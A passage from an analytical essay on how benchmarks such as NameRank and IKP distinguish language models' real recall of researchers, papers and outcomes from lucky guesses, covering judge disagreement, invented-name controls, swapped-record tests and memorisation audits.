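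In seven of ten pairs, the artifact scored higher than its creator. Tianshou, a software library for training AI systems, scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. Choosing pairs from well-known software probably exaggerates this pattern, because many creators of such software are less famous than what they made. The result still matters for the artifact requirement, because a model can recall an artifact well without connecting it to the person in the question. Only a quarter of the answers about Weng mentioned Tianshou.

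Li and Shi also found that differences between entities explained 56% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between models explained 9%. They conclude that the score measures the entity rather than the choice of models. That may be right, but it doesn't rule out guessing, since some people are easier to guess about than others.

#### Changing the wording

Li and Shi tested whether wording matters by asking about 136 entities in four ways. The overall recognition rate stayed between 0.50 and 0.53, and any two wordings produced the same verdict on 90–91% of answers. All four versions allowed the model to say "unknown" and asked for about 150 words, so the test doesn't show how either instruction affects guessing. Stable answers also don't prove knowledge, because Saynova and colleagues found that models often repeat the same guess when a question is reworded.

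#### Replacing the judge with text similarity

A simpler test could measure how closely an answer resembles the reference text instead of using a judge. Software converts both texts into lists of numbers and compares them, with 1 as the highest similarity. Excluding refusals, recognised answers averaged 0.88 and unrecognised ones 0.80. Li and Shi report that the two groups overlap too much for any cut-off to separate them. For example, an invented biography of a networking researcher resembles a real one because both are about networking.

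The comparison shows that similarity can't reproduce the judge's verdicts, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right. The judge rejected 34% of the answers that weren't refusals (43,831 of about 128,000), which gives a rough idea of how often models answer when they can't give a creditable fact.

#### Naming the artifact in the question

If the judge credited models for repeating the question, adding the name of a creator's best-known work to the question should raise the score. Li and Shi tried this with 11 creators, and recognition changed by an average of −0.01. An earlier scoring method, which rewarded answers for covering more of the reference text, had shown an increase because models repeated the work's name. The yes-or-no rule seems to have fixed this problem.

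Individual results varied around the average. Weng's score rose by 0.11, or four models, and two other people's fell by the same amount. According to the paper's text, the change was positive only for the two least-known creators, but its table shows increases for four.

*A NameRank Case Study of Jarrett Ye and FSRS* (2026), written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6, reports a much larger effect. Ye is a developer who worked on FSRS, an algorithm that schedules flashcard reviews. Of 37 models, 14 recognised Ye from a description that left out FSRS, and 28 did when the description called Ye the creator of FSRS.

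The case study attributes the increase to the cue, which may have helped models retrieve what they had learned about Ye. Another possible explanation is that the judge counted facts about the algorithm as facts about Ye. In the same study, 31 models recognised FSRS. A model that knew about FSRS but not Ye could mention that the flashcard program Anki uses it, which is true, specific and absent from the question.

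This loophole may have been hard to detect in Li and Shi's test because at least eight of the 11 creators already scored 0.72 or higher. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Weng's score rose only modestly even though most models recognised Tianshou. Ye is also just one person. Until someone tests more creators who are less famous than their work, the safest choice is to keep artifacts out of the question.

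### What counts as "non-guessable" depends on the judge

Li and Shi had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 regrade 538 answers with the same reference texts and instructions. Gemini and Claude gave the same verdict on 94% of them. GPT-5.1 agreed with Gemini on 84% and with Claude on 83%, and it was much stricter about researchers:

| Group | Gemini | Claude | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors listed in OpenAI's GPT-5 report | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
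| Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Little-known researchers | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Open-source software | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| All answers | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

All three judges put these groups in the same order, but GPT-5.1 lowers some groups' scores more than others: by 0.15 for open-source software, 0.24 for little-known researchers and 0.30 for faculty. The gap between little-known researchers and Olympiad medallists is 0.30 when Gemini is the judge and 0.15 when GPT-5.1 is. These differences contradict Li and Shi's description of GPT-5.1 as uniformly stricter, which they use to argue that the shift doesn't affect comparisons between groups.

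Li and Shi don't report human verdicts on these answers, so it's unclear which judge is most accurate. GPT-5.1 may reject true facts that it can't confirm, or Gemini and Claude may credit facts that are too easy to guess. Gemini and Claude's close agreement doesn't show that they're right, because both could be lenient in the same way.

The instructions allow both interpretations. If a model answers that a networking researcher has published at SIGCOMM, one judge might credit this as a specific fact, while another might reject it because so many networking researchers publish there. A fixed list of acceptable artifacts leaves less to the judge's discretion, but someone still has to choose the list well, and IKP's list includes conferences.

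### Why invented people don't reveal the guess rate

Li and Shi also asked the models about 45 invented people and things, after searching the web for each name. Each had a realistic description and an invented reference text. Scores averaged 0.01 for the 41 invented people and artifacts and 0.06 for the four invented papers. Across 36 models, the judge therefore credited roughly 15 of 1,476 answers in the first group and 9 of 144 in the second. Li and Shi conclude that a score above these levels reflects recognition rather than guessing.

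This conclusion goes too far. A guess about a real person can be right by luck, because the person has real employers, papers and co-authors. Suppose a model guesses that an unfamiliar networking researcher has worked with a famous networking professor. If the researcher is real, the guess will sometimes be true and the judge may be able to confirm it, but it can't be true of an invented researcher. The control therefore mainly measures how often the judge credits claims that have no basis.

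The invented reference texts complicate this slightly, since a guess could match one by chance. Li and Shi built these texts the same way as the real ones, but they don't report whether the invented facts are as predictable as real facts. If the text lists made-up co-authors and systems, a match is almost impossible. Real co-authors are easier to guess because they include prominent people whom models are likely to name.

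The higher score for invented papers also seems to come from the judge accepting unconfirmed claims. Li and Shi explain that descriptive titles invite plausible guesses about a paper's topic and venue, which the judge can't always refute. But under their rule, the judge should give credit only for claims it has confirmed.

Refusals can also make the score look lower. Li and Shi note that the strongest models almost always refused or earned no credit on invented names. If the models answered only a fifth of these questions, a score of 0.01 would mean the judge credited 5% of the answers they gave. Models may also answer more often when a name is real but obscure.

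*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested eight models on 50 personal attributes, using 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Most models answered less consistently about the invented people, which suggests that the models had less information to draw on. But answers about invented people can't show how often a model's guesses would be right, because an invented person has no actual eye colour or native language.

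Staufer and Morehouse then tested GPT-4o on 303 ordinary residents of the European Union. It was at least 60% accurate on 11 of the 50 attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. Many of these answers were probably guesses based on the name or on what is common in Europe. Guessing could also explain why GPT-4o correctly predicted blue eyes. The researchers point out that brown is the most common eye colour worldwide, but blue eyes are much more common in Europe than they are globally.

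NameRank wouldn't give credit for such easily guessed attributes, so its guess rate must be far lower than 60%. But a test with invented people wouldn't have detected even a 60% guess rate.

#### Using obscure real people to set a limit

Real people whom models barely know provide better evidence. Li and Shi tested all 49 bronze medallists from China's 2009 national informatics olympiad, who averaged 0.019. The guess rate for these people, counting refusals, is therefore at most about 2%. This limit may not apply to researchers, because the judge follows a stricter rule for medallists and because researchers' topics and collaborators are easier to predict.

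Whether a guess rate of a few percent matters depends on the score. The last three columns of this table give the share of credited answers that would be lucky if the guess rate were 1%, 2% or 5%:

| Group | Score | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known researchers | 0.40 | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| Contributors listed in OpenAI's GPT-5 report | 0.09 | 10% | 21% | 53% |
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.03 | 33% | 66% | Not possible |

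The guess rate for the last group must be below 5%, because guessing at that rate would alone produce a score higher than 0.03. Lucky guesses can't explain the scores of well-known people or software, but they could account for much of the credit near the bottom of the scale.

### Scoring an answer against another person's record

A tester could measure the guess rate more directly by keeping the answers about real people and swapping the records:

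1. Take a model's answer about a researcher, A.
2. Choose another researcher, B, who works in the same field, has a similar number of citations and has never published with A.
3. Replace A's name and description with B's, and have the judge grade the answer against B's record.
4. Repeat this with several other researchers in place of B, and average the results.

The model was never asked about B, so any credit comes from a chance match. "EbbRT" would match almost no other researcher's record, but "Computer architecture, ISCA" would match those of many computer architects. Those matches would quickly expose the problem with accepting conferences in IKP.

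Suppose 40% of answers earn credit with the right record and 3% with a swapped one. With the earlier correction for guessing, the estimated share of researchers the models can recall a fact about is (0.40 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03), or about 38%. If 15% earned credit with a swapped record, the estimate would fall to 29%.

The answers that fail against A's own record are the most useful to swap. A model that can recall A's work will name A's papers, which rarely belong to anyone else. A model that is guessing will probably name typical topics and prominent people, which match more people's records. Mixing the two kinds would make guessing look less successful than it is.

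The choice of B affects the result too. If A and B work in the same laboratory, they may share facts that a model could not have guessed, so the guess rate will look too high. If their names suggest different countries, a guess based on A's name is less likely to fit B, and the rate will look too low. Using several people in place of B makes the result depend less on any one choice.

The judge's own knowledge could also interfere. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and tested whether 13 judges would still grade by the reference. On a set of mostly "who" questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 70.9% when the false answer was chosen at random from answers of the same type. On science questions it fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 lost only 0.4 and 2.3 points, respectively. The judges were especially likely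 to reject answers that matched the false reference.

In a swapped-record test, that mistake would hide chance matches. A judge that recognised EbbRT as Schatzberg's work might also credit the answer even though EbbRT isn't in B's record. Changing the name and description should reduce both errors. A simple program that searches B's record for exact titles and names would avoid them but miss looser matches. A mismatched record can also make a judge more critical in general. Kumar and colleagues found that a plausible but wrong document increased false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

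Neither the IKP paper nor the NameRank paper reports a swapped-record test, and there seems to be no published example for factual recall about people. *When the Text Is Silent* comes close, because it checks answers about invented names against real people's records, so a guess can match a real fact. In research on memorised books, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) measures chance overlap by comparing models' text with unrelated books.

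The closest example of swapping people's records comes from online shopping. In *BanglaShop-CRS*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2026) used a language model to write Bangla conversations based on real customers' purchases and reviews. Annotators rated 200 claims from these conversations from 0 (unsupported) to 4 (fully supported) against either the right customer's record or that of a random customer from the same product category.

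The paper gives two conflicting sets of results. In the main text, the average rating is 2.87 with the customer's own record and 1.35 with a stranger's, which suggests that the claims reflect the individual customer. In the appendix, the averages are 3.07 and 2.85. The small gap suggests that most of the claims would fit almost anyone who buys similar products, so the 3.07 alone is little evidence that they reflect the individual customer.

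NameRank would be a good place to try the method on factual recall, because Li and Shi have released their questions, reference texts and model answers. A tester wouldn't need to query the 36 models again and could start with the answers about researchers among the 43,831 that the judge rejected.

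## The same method in tests for memorised papers and records

Checkable details also help in tests of how well models predict outcomes. Many of these tests use outcomes that are already public, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or whether a drug reached the next stage of trials. A model may get one right by reasoning well or because the answer was in its training data. Asking the model what it remembers doesn't show which happened if the answer is only "accepted" or "rejected", because a guess will often be right.

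*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), which tests models on prediction-market questions, also requires an artifact. If the model remembers the event, it must add details such as the final score, date, venue or key numbers that "would only be known from memory". If it doesn't, it must mark the event as unrecognised, invent nothing and still give its best forecast. Some of these details are stronger evidence of memory than others, because a model could easily guess a football score of 2–1 but not a basketball score of 112–97.

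### Claimed memories of a yes-or-no decision

In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict from a machine-learning paper's content whether a conference would accept it, and compared them with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's training data runs to December 2025, so it could include the 2025 decisions of ICLR, a leading conference that publishes its decisions, but not the 2026 decisions.

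To check for memory, the researchers took 200 ICLR papers from those two years, half of them accepted, and asked GPT-5.5 in five ways whether it remembered the decision:

| What the model received | 2025: claimed to remember | 2025: claims that were right | 2026: claimed to remember | 2026: claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 30% | 79% | 7% | 50% |
| Title and abstract | 22% | 65% | 4% | 75% |
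| Title, abstract and a choice of answers | 33% | 65% | 0% | – |
| First sentence after the abstract | 52% | 54% | 25% | 48% |
| A prompt worded as if it could look up the outcome | 44% | 51% | 25% | 48% |

The 2026 columns are a control, because no model can remember those decisions. GPT-5.5 still claimed to remember the decisions for up to a quarter of the papers, and about half of the decisions it gave were right by luck.

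Across both years and a second set of machine-learning papers, the claims were right 50–73% of the time, depending on the wording. Even these figures overstate what GPT-5.5 remembered, because it answered "accept" for 65% of the ICLR papers it claimed to remember. If 70% of those papers had been accepted, a model that always answered "accept" would be right 70% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. GPT-5.5 scored 44% on this measure, below the 50% a model would get by always giving the same answer.

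That average could include a few real memories. The 79% for titles from 2025 covers about 28 papers, and Konan and colleagues don't give a balanced figure for that group alone. But if GPT-5.5 often retrieved decisions from memory, it should have predicted them better for papers it recognised. It was right for 58% of the ICLR papers it claimed to remember under at least one wording, and for 65% of the rest.

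### Details that are harder to infer

In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models to predict the findings of economics and finance papers, such as whether a higher subsidy increased the take-up of insurance. The possible answers were a positive, negative, mixed or no significant effect. A model can often guess correctly because positive effects are so common. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, was right on 57% of the economics questions, and its other scores suggest that it answered "positive" almost every time.

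The memory test used the same descriptions for 68 papers but asked each model to identify the source. Lee and colleagues counted a paper as recalled only if the model gave its title, at least one of its authors and its journal. Closed models managed this for 22.7% of the papers on average, and open models for 0.6%. The averages hide large differences:

| Model | Title right | An author right | Journal right | All three right | Accuracy on economics questions |
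|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 87% | 78% | 78% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 59% | 43% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 25% | 19% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7% | 6% | 19% | 0% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 3% | 15% | 0% | 55% |

The journal is the weakest of the three details because a model can guess it, as with conferences in IKP. All the papers appeared in one of eight famous journals, so a model that names a famous journal will sometimes be right. Qwen3 32B named the correct journal for 13 papers but didn't get all three details right for any paper. A model can also guess part of some titles, since economists often put the cause and effect they studied in the title. Requiring the author as well removes most of these lucky matches.

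Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 53 of the 68 papers, which is very strong evidence that it had learned about them. But it predicted the findings of those papers no more accurately than the findings of the others. Across the models, the correlation between identifying a paper and predicting its finding ranged from −0.12 to 0.14, and no correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests. With only 68 papers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.24 to be significant even without that correction, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from memory. The models that identified the most papers also tended to do best on the main task, but this could be because stronger models are better at both.

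In medicine, Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, asked Claude Opus 5 whether drug development for each of 286 gene-disease pairs had advanced beyond Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials. The model was right 78% of the time with the names and a file of genetic evidence, and 84% with only the names. When they kept the evidence but replaced the names with meaningless codes, accuracy fell to 53%, about what the model would get by always giving the more common answer.

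The names clearly mattered, but they could have helped the model recall either relevant biology or the recorded outcome. Brilli and Georgila therefore asked the model what the database recorded for each pair, including the highest phase reached and the number of development programmes, and let it answer "unknown". On the 238 pairs for which it gave a phase, its recalled outcomes were 84% accurate and its earlier predictions were 85% accurate. The two sets of answers agreed on 94% of the pairs.

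That agreement could mean that the model had predicted from memory, or that its "memories" were predictions too. The number of programmes is better evidence, because biology alone doesn't determine how many programmes companies have started. The model gave a number for 218 pairs, and its numbers had a rank correlation of 0.654 with those in the database, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

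A model could get the order roughly right without remembering the database if it had learned which drug targets companies pursue most. Brilli and Georgila also found the correlation among pairs of similar prominence, which makes this explanation less likely. The share of counts that matched exactly would be stronger evidence of memorisation, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the numbers.

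The study also included pairs that the model should not have recognised. The model claimed to recognise 73% of the main pairs, 38% of 32 real pairs without clinical programmes and two of 32 pairs (6%) that were absent from the records, so it probably wasn't claiming recognition indiscriminately. But as in *EconCausal*, recognising a pair was not significantly linked to predicting its outcome correctly, so the test can't show that memory produced any particular prediction.

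### When the model gives no detail to check

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of the studies where it produced a usable result. In 24%, it also came within 0.05 of the original effect size, measured in Cohen's d (the difference between two groups in standard deviations).

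The researchers then gave the model each paper's reference and main claim without the data, and asked it to fill in a form with these fields:

- whether it knew the paper (yes, uncertain or no)
- the main finding and the direction of the effect
- the type and value of the test statistic, its degrees of freedom and the sample size
- its confidence in these memories, from 1 to 10

Getting the direction right is almost no evidence of memory, because the claim in the prompt already gives it. The test statistic is much harder to guess, and the researchers could convert it into an effect size. The model reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers, but none of its recalled effect sizes was within 0.20 of the published one. Explicit recall therefore can't explain much of the main result, and even perfect recall of all 14 papers would cover only 8% of the studies.

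None of the effect sizes matched, which is odd because a range of 0.20 in either direction is wide. If a plausible guess had a 30% chance of falling within it, 14 guesses would all miss less than 1% of the time. More likely, the model left the number blank for many of these papers, since the form's instructions were to write "unknown" rather than guess.

*PaperScorer* has a similar result. Konan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to continue each paper's abstract from its title, and compared the text with the original using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score was at most 0.004 for every group of papers. Serious attempts would score higher, because even unrelated abstracts share words such as "we" and "the". GPT-5.5 probably declined to continue most of the abstracts.

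*AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of model-generated scientific ideas, makes this easier to see because it reports refusals. When the researchers asked 21 models to recite the background sections of particular papers, the average ROUGE-L was 0.014, and 91% of responses disclaimed knowledge of the paper. If those responses scored zero, the remaining 9% averaged about 0.16, roughly the overlap expected between two texts on the same topic. The low average thus combines many refusals with a few poor attempts. Testers should report the two separately, because a refusal is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than a failed attempt.

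### Using new papers to measure guessing

Papers that appeared after a model's training data ended are a better control than invented people. Their methods and findings are real, so a guess can be right, but the model can't have memorised them.

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, used an audit that illustrates this. They wanted to measure how much help models need to come up with the main idea of a future paper, which only makes sense if the models haven't already learned about that paper. The audit works in three steps:

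1. Give the model only the paper's title, cut at the colon because subtitles often describe the method.
2. Ask for the research problem, method, technical approach and findings.
3. Have a judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, score how well the answer agrees with a summary of the real paper, from 0 to 100.

The researchers ran the audit on Claude Opus 5 with 849 prominent papers from May 2023 to August 2026. The average score fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for those from December, close to the end of the model's training data. Titles are unlikely to have become so much less informative in one month, so most of the drop is probably due to papers the model had not memorised.

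Wen and colleagues excluded any paper on which a model scored 80 or more. On the 87 papers in the final test, all from May 2026 or later, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27, Claude Opus 5 averaged 23 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.5. If the first two models hadn't learned about these papers, their averages show roughly how closely a model can match a paper by guessing from its title alone. Astra's much lower score may mean that it rarely guessed.

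The audit is better at catching obvious recall than at proving that a paper is new to a model. A paper that a model partly remembers could score 60 and stay in the test, and a model that refuses whenever it is unsure would pass easily. The published audit results list Claude Fable 5 rather than Fable 5.1, the version that did best on the main task. The papers' dates probably protect the test more than the audit does.

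### Choosing the detail from a list

In the studies above, the model usually has to produce the detail itself, but Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) used multiple-choice questions in *LLM-Metrics*. They proposed measuring a paper's impact by how well language models remember it, and tested 17 models on the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers. Each question has one right answer and three or four wrong ones, so random guessing is correct 20–25% of the time.

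The average score was about 0.35 to 0.40, where 1 means every answer was right, and a large part of this could be luck. On papers with no citations, for example, Llama 3.2 3B chose the right answer 32% of the time and a wrong one 33% of the time, and otherwise mostly refused. By the earlier formula for lucky answers, 33 wrong guesses per 100 questions should come with 8 to 11 lucky ones, or about a quarter to a third of its right answers.

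The title questions may give away their answers. The paper gives their wording as "Which of the following is the title of the paper", followed by the correct title, so the model would only have to copy it. These questions make up 27% of the test, so if the template is accurate, a model that copied the titles and guessed everything else would score 42–45%, more than the reported average. The printed template could be a mistake, since the researchers state that no question contains clues to its answer.

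Memory scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with citation counts. Guessing wouldn't produce this correlation if every paper were equally easy to guess, but some may be easier than others. Questions about authors best separated highly cited papers from the rest. A model could answer some of these by choosing the researcher it associates most strongly with the topic, and well-known researchers also tend to attract more citations. Shen and colleagues take the result as a sign that models are trained on more text about papers by prominent authors, which could also be true. Asking the model to name an author without a list of options would help distinguish these explanations.

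### Why a missing detail proves little

A correct detail is stronger evidence that a model remembers an outcome than a missing detail is that it doesn't. Suppose a model that remembers the outcome can also supply a matching detail 30% of the time, while a model that doesn't remember it does so by luck 1% of the time. If a tester starts with a 50% probability that the model remembers the outcome, a matching detail raises that probability to 97%. A missing detail lowers it only to 41%, because a model that remembers the outcome would usually fail to supply the detail too.

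Multiple-choice questions, by contrast, are better at showing that a model doesn't remember a detail than that it does. If a model would answer correctly 90% of the time when it remembers the detail and 25% of the time when it doesn't, and the two cases start out equally likely, a right answer raises the probability that it remembers from 50% to only 78%, while a wrong answer lowers it to 12%.

A model may well remember an outcome without its details, because a list of accepted papers may appear on many websites, while a paper's exact test statistic may appear only in the paper. Exposure to a paper can also help a model in ways that no recall question would detect. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that a model that can't state a study's effect size might still interpret the study's claim better, or write more suitable code, because it was trained on the paper. Lee and colleagues caution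 that a model may have learned a paper's finding even if it can't identify the paper.

A tester who finds no recalled details can look for memory in other ways, such as comparing a model's accuracy on outcomes from before and after the end of its training data. In *EconCausal*, closed models were on average 4.7 points less accurate at predicting findings from papers newer than August 2025, while open models were 1.0 point more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most papers, fell by 8.4 points. Memory may have contributed to that drop, but the new questions also covered a different mix of papers.

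Comparing two models on the same outcomes partly avoids this problem. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) does this with forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Claude's training data ended later than GPT-5.5's, so only Claude could have seen the outcomes of 93 trials. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been largest on those trials. It was 0.010 there, compared with 0.237 on 43 trials whose outcomes neither model could have seen. A separate test in the study found direct evidence of recall, so models can remember some outcomes even when memory doesn't explain which model forecasts better. The comparison is imperfect because training data often contains little text from its final months, so Claude may never have seen many of the 93 outcomes.

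Hiding names, as Brilli and Georgila did, is another option that doesn't depend on what a model will recall. They also tried it on 96 questions about biology papers. When the prompt included the passage containing the answer, the model was right 99% of the time with or without the names. Without the passage, it was right 53% of the time with names and 40% without them. But hiding names keeps the model from using legitimate background knowledge as well as any memorised answer, so the 13-point gap doesn't directly measure memorisation.

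## What the requirement misses, and when another question form is better

If a model correctly places a researcher in computer networking but can't name a paper, system, employer or co-author, the judge can't tell whether it guessed the field or knows the field and nothing else. A model could learn only the field from a news article that quotes the researcher as "a networking expert".

Giving no credit for a bare label works best for obscure researchers, where most bare labels are guesses. It is much less accurate for famous ones. Suppose a model knows the field but no artifact for 20 of 100 famous researchers, and knows nothing about another 20 but guesses their fields, getting about 4 right. Label-only grading then overcounts the fields the model knows by about 4, while half credit undercounts them by 8 and no credit by 20. These errors don't affect a tester who only wants to count the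 researchers about whom a model can recall something specific, because a bare label doesn't count toward that total.

Li's Wikidata questions show that a model can recall one fact about an entity more reliably than another. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models answered 73% of questions about the name correctly but only 47% of questions about the founding year. For entities with one to five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. Nearly every text about a famous bridge includes its name, but few mention the year it opened. Similarly, a researcher's name and field could appear together in many texts that don't mention any of their work.

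### Facts that a model has stored but can't retrieve

A missing artifact doesn't always mean that the model never learned one. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that models lack from facts that they have stored but can't produce. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the venue where the English rock band Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club), and tested 13 models with ten questions per fact:

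- Two prompts gave the model the Wikipedia article up to the point where the fact appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. The researchers counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either prompt were right.
- Four questions came without the article. Two asked where Oasis played their first gig, and two asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The fact counted as known only if the model passed the same mark on all four.
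- Four more questions were multiple-choice versions.

The models answered each question eight times, both with and without "thinking" (reasoning step by step before the answer).

| Share of the facts | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and known without thinking | 36% | 62% | 72% |
| Stored but known only with thinking | 9% | 22% | 15% |
| Stored but not known even with thinking | 32% | 12% | 11% |
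| Not stored | about 24% | about 5% | about 2% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that retrieval, rather than storage, is now the main limit on the strongest models. But their definitions make the gap between stored and known facts look larger than it would for a single question. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two attempts, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass at least one of two 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time. On questions that run in the same direction as the one about where the gig took place, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts without thinking and 95% with it.

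Retrieval is harder for little-known subjects. GPT-5 had stored 91% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 98% of those from the most-read fifth. Without thinking, it recalled only 53% of the stored facts from the least-read pages, compared with 78% from the most-read pages.

Recall also depends on the order of names in the training text. When the answer came earlier in the article than the name in the question, as with "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?", GPT-5's recall of stored facts fell from 83% to 74%. An artifact question names a person and asks for their work, which matches the order of a reference list, where authors come before titles. But a paper's title page puts the title first, and a software manual usually introduces the software before its developers. A model that learned about EbbRT mainly from such pages might recall Dan Schatzberg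 when given EbbRT more easily than it recalls EbbRT when given his name.

These storage rates probably don't apply to IKP's hardest researchers, few of whom are likely to have a Wikipedia page. In Li's results, thinking helped in 18 of 30 comparisons and raised overall scores by only 2.3 points on average. The gain was largest on T3 and T4 and disappeared on T7, as expected if most models had stored nothing about those researchers. Some models still have a lot to retrieve. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% on T6 without thinking and 46.4% with it, although better guesses or fewer refusals could explain some of that increase.

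Facts that a model stores but can't recall also complicate IKP's size estimates, because the theory behind those estimates concerns what a model stores. In the Wikipedia test, Gemma 3 27B couldn't recall about 41% of its stored facts even with thinking, while Gemini 3 Pro missed about 11%. Counting only recalled facts would therefore understate Gemma's storage much more than Gemini's. Li's fitted line accounts for the average effect, but not for the differences between models of similar size.

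Multiple-choice questions can recover some of what open questions miss. In the harder direction, GPT-5 picked the right answer for 91% of the stored facts but could produce it for only 74%. A tester could follow up on a bare label with five multiple-choice questions about the researcher's papers, employers and co-authors, each with four options from the same field. A model that picked at random would get at least four right 1.6% of the time, while one with a 90% chance of recognising each right answer would do so 92% of the time. The calculation assumes that the five answers are independent and that nothing in the wrong options gives the right ones away.

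### Models that volunteer more evidence

Credit for an artifact depends on what a model mentions as well as what it knows. This may be why Claude models earned full credit about 16 percentage points more often than was typical in the outside audit.

If all of these extra full-credit answers would otherwise have earned half credit, Claude models gain 8 points on researcher questions and about 2 points on the seven-tier average. On Li's fitted line, that makes a model look about 1.3 times as large. Claude's frequent refusals lower its size estimates, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

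Even when everything in an answer is true, a longer answer is more likely to match the evidence record, because the record is incomplete. If the record contains 60% of the true facts that a model might mention about someone, a model that names one fact has a 60% chance of a match. A model that names four has a 97% chance of at least one match, if the matches are independent. The second model may know no more than the first, which followed the instruction to "name one".

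The 16-point gap could have other causes. Claude models may recall more artifacts. They also refuse often, so the answers they do give may concern researchers they have more information about. Comparing models only on researchers whose subfield they all named correctly would remove some of these differences. If a bare label earns a full point in IKP's published scores, as some of its tables suggest, volunteering evidence can't have raised those scores much.

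The judge may add a length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested how different judges chose between two answers when one was longer. Gemini and Llama judges favoured answers with added filler, Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. IKP's judge is a Gemini model, but length may influence it less because it looks for matches in a record instead of choosing the better of two answers.

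A fixed answer format would remove most of the advantage of a long answer. The question could ask for two lines:

- Field: one subfield, or "unknown"
- Work: one paper, system or co-author, or "unknown"

A program would pass only the first entry on each line to the judge. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up test of short factual questions, does something similar through the judge's instructions. Haas, Yona and colleagues had a judge grade the same answers ten times, then read the ones whose grades varied most. Extra information was a common source of confusion, so they told the judge to grade only the part that answers the question. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as no attempt.

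The format may prompt a model to invent something to fill an empty line. It also doesn't correct for differences in how often models decline to answer. When the research group Epoch AI ran *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction not to abstain, which it chose after trying nine wordings on 12 models, and it withdrew its earlier scores.

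That instruction suits a test where guesses rarely succeed, so it would work better with an artifact question than a label-only one, though it would produce more fabrications.

### Well-known tools and common names

Asking for an artifact also changes who does well in the test. Li found that at least 86% of models recognised each researcher linked to a tool with its own Wikipedia page or at least 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with an average of 34% for other researchers with similar citation counts. The 86% may not be a firm minimum, because Li also links a researcher named Psaras to IPFS, a widely used file-sharing system, but only 69% of models recognised Psaras.

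Most of this difference probably reflects what models have learned. Tutorials, documentation and news articles about a popular tool can repeat its maker's name thousands of times, while a respected paper may mention its authors only on its title page and in reference lists. But the test may widen the difference, because the evidence record has a separate field for named systems. A model asked about someone who built a famous system can cite that system, whose name it has seen often. If the person wrote equally good papers without naming anything, the model has to recall a title, an employer or a colleague instead.

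Comparing credit for the subfield alone with credit for both parts would separate these effects. If tool makers led by 40 points on the subfield and by 52 on the full question, the requirement would account for 12 points of the lead. Li doesn't report this split.

For names, the test itself probably contributes more. Part of the gap between common East Asian names (22.6% recognised) and uniquely spelled ones (44.6%) must come from the models. If the training text mentions a dozen people called Wei Zhang, a model will have trouble linking a paper to the right one. But even a model with perfect knowledge can fail when questions are ambiguous or records have been merged.

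Shared names could explain the whole gap only if about half of the questions about common East Asian names were impossible to answer correctly. That seems too high, but the true share could be large. Li later flagged 17% of all researcher questions for shared names, and the rate in this group is surely higher. The recognition analysis covers all 345 researchers, so it apparently includes the flagged questions. An easy check would be to repeat the analysis without them. A better check would be to add a detail about each person to the question and give no credit for repeating it. Any gap that remained would then mostly reflect the models, provided the records were right.

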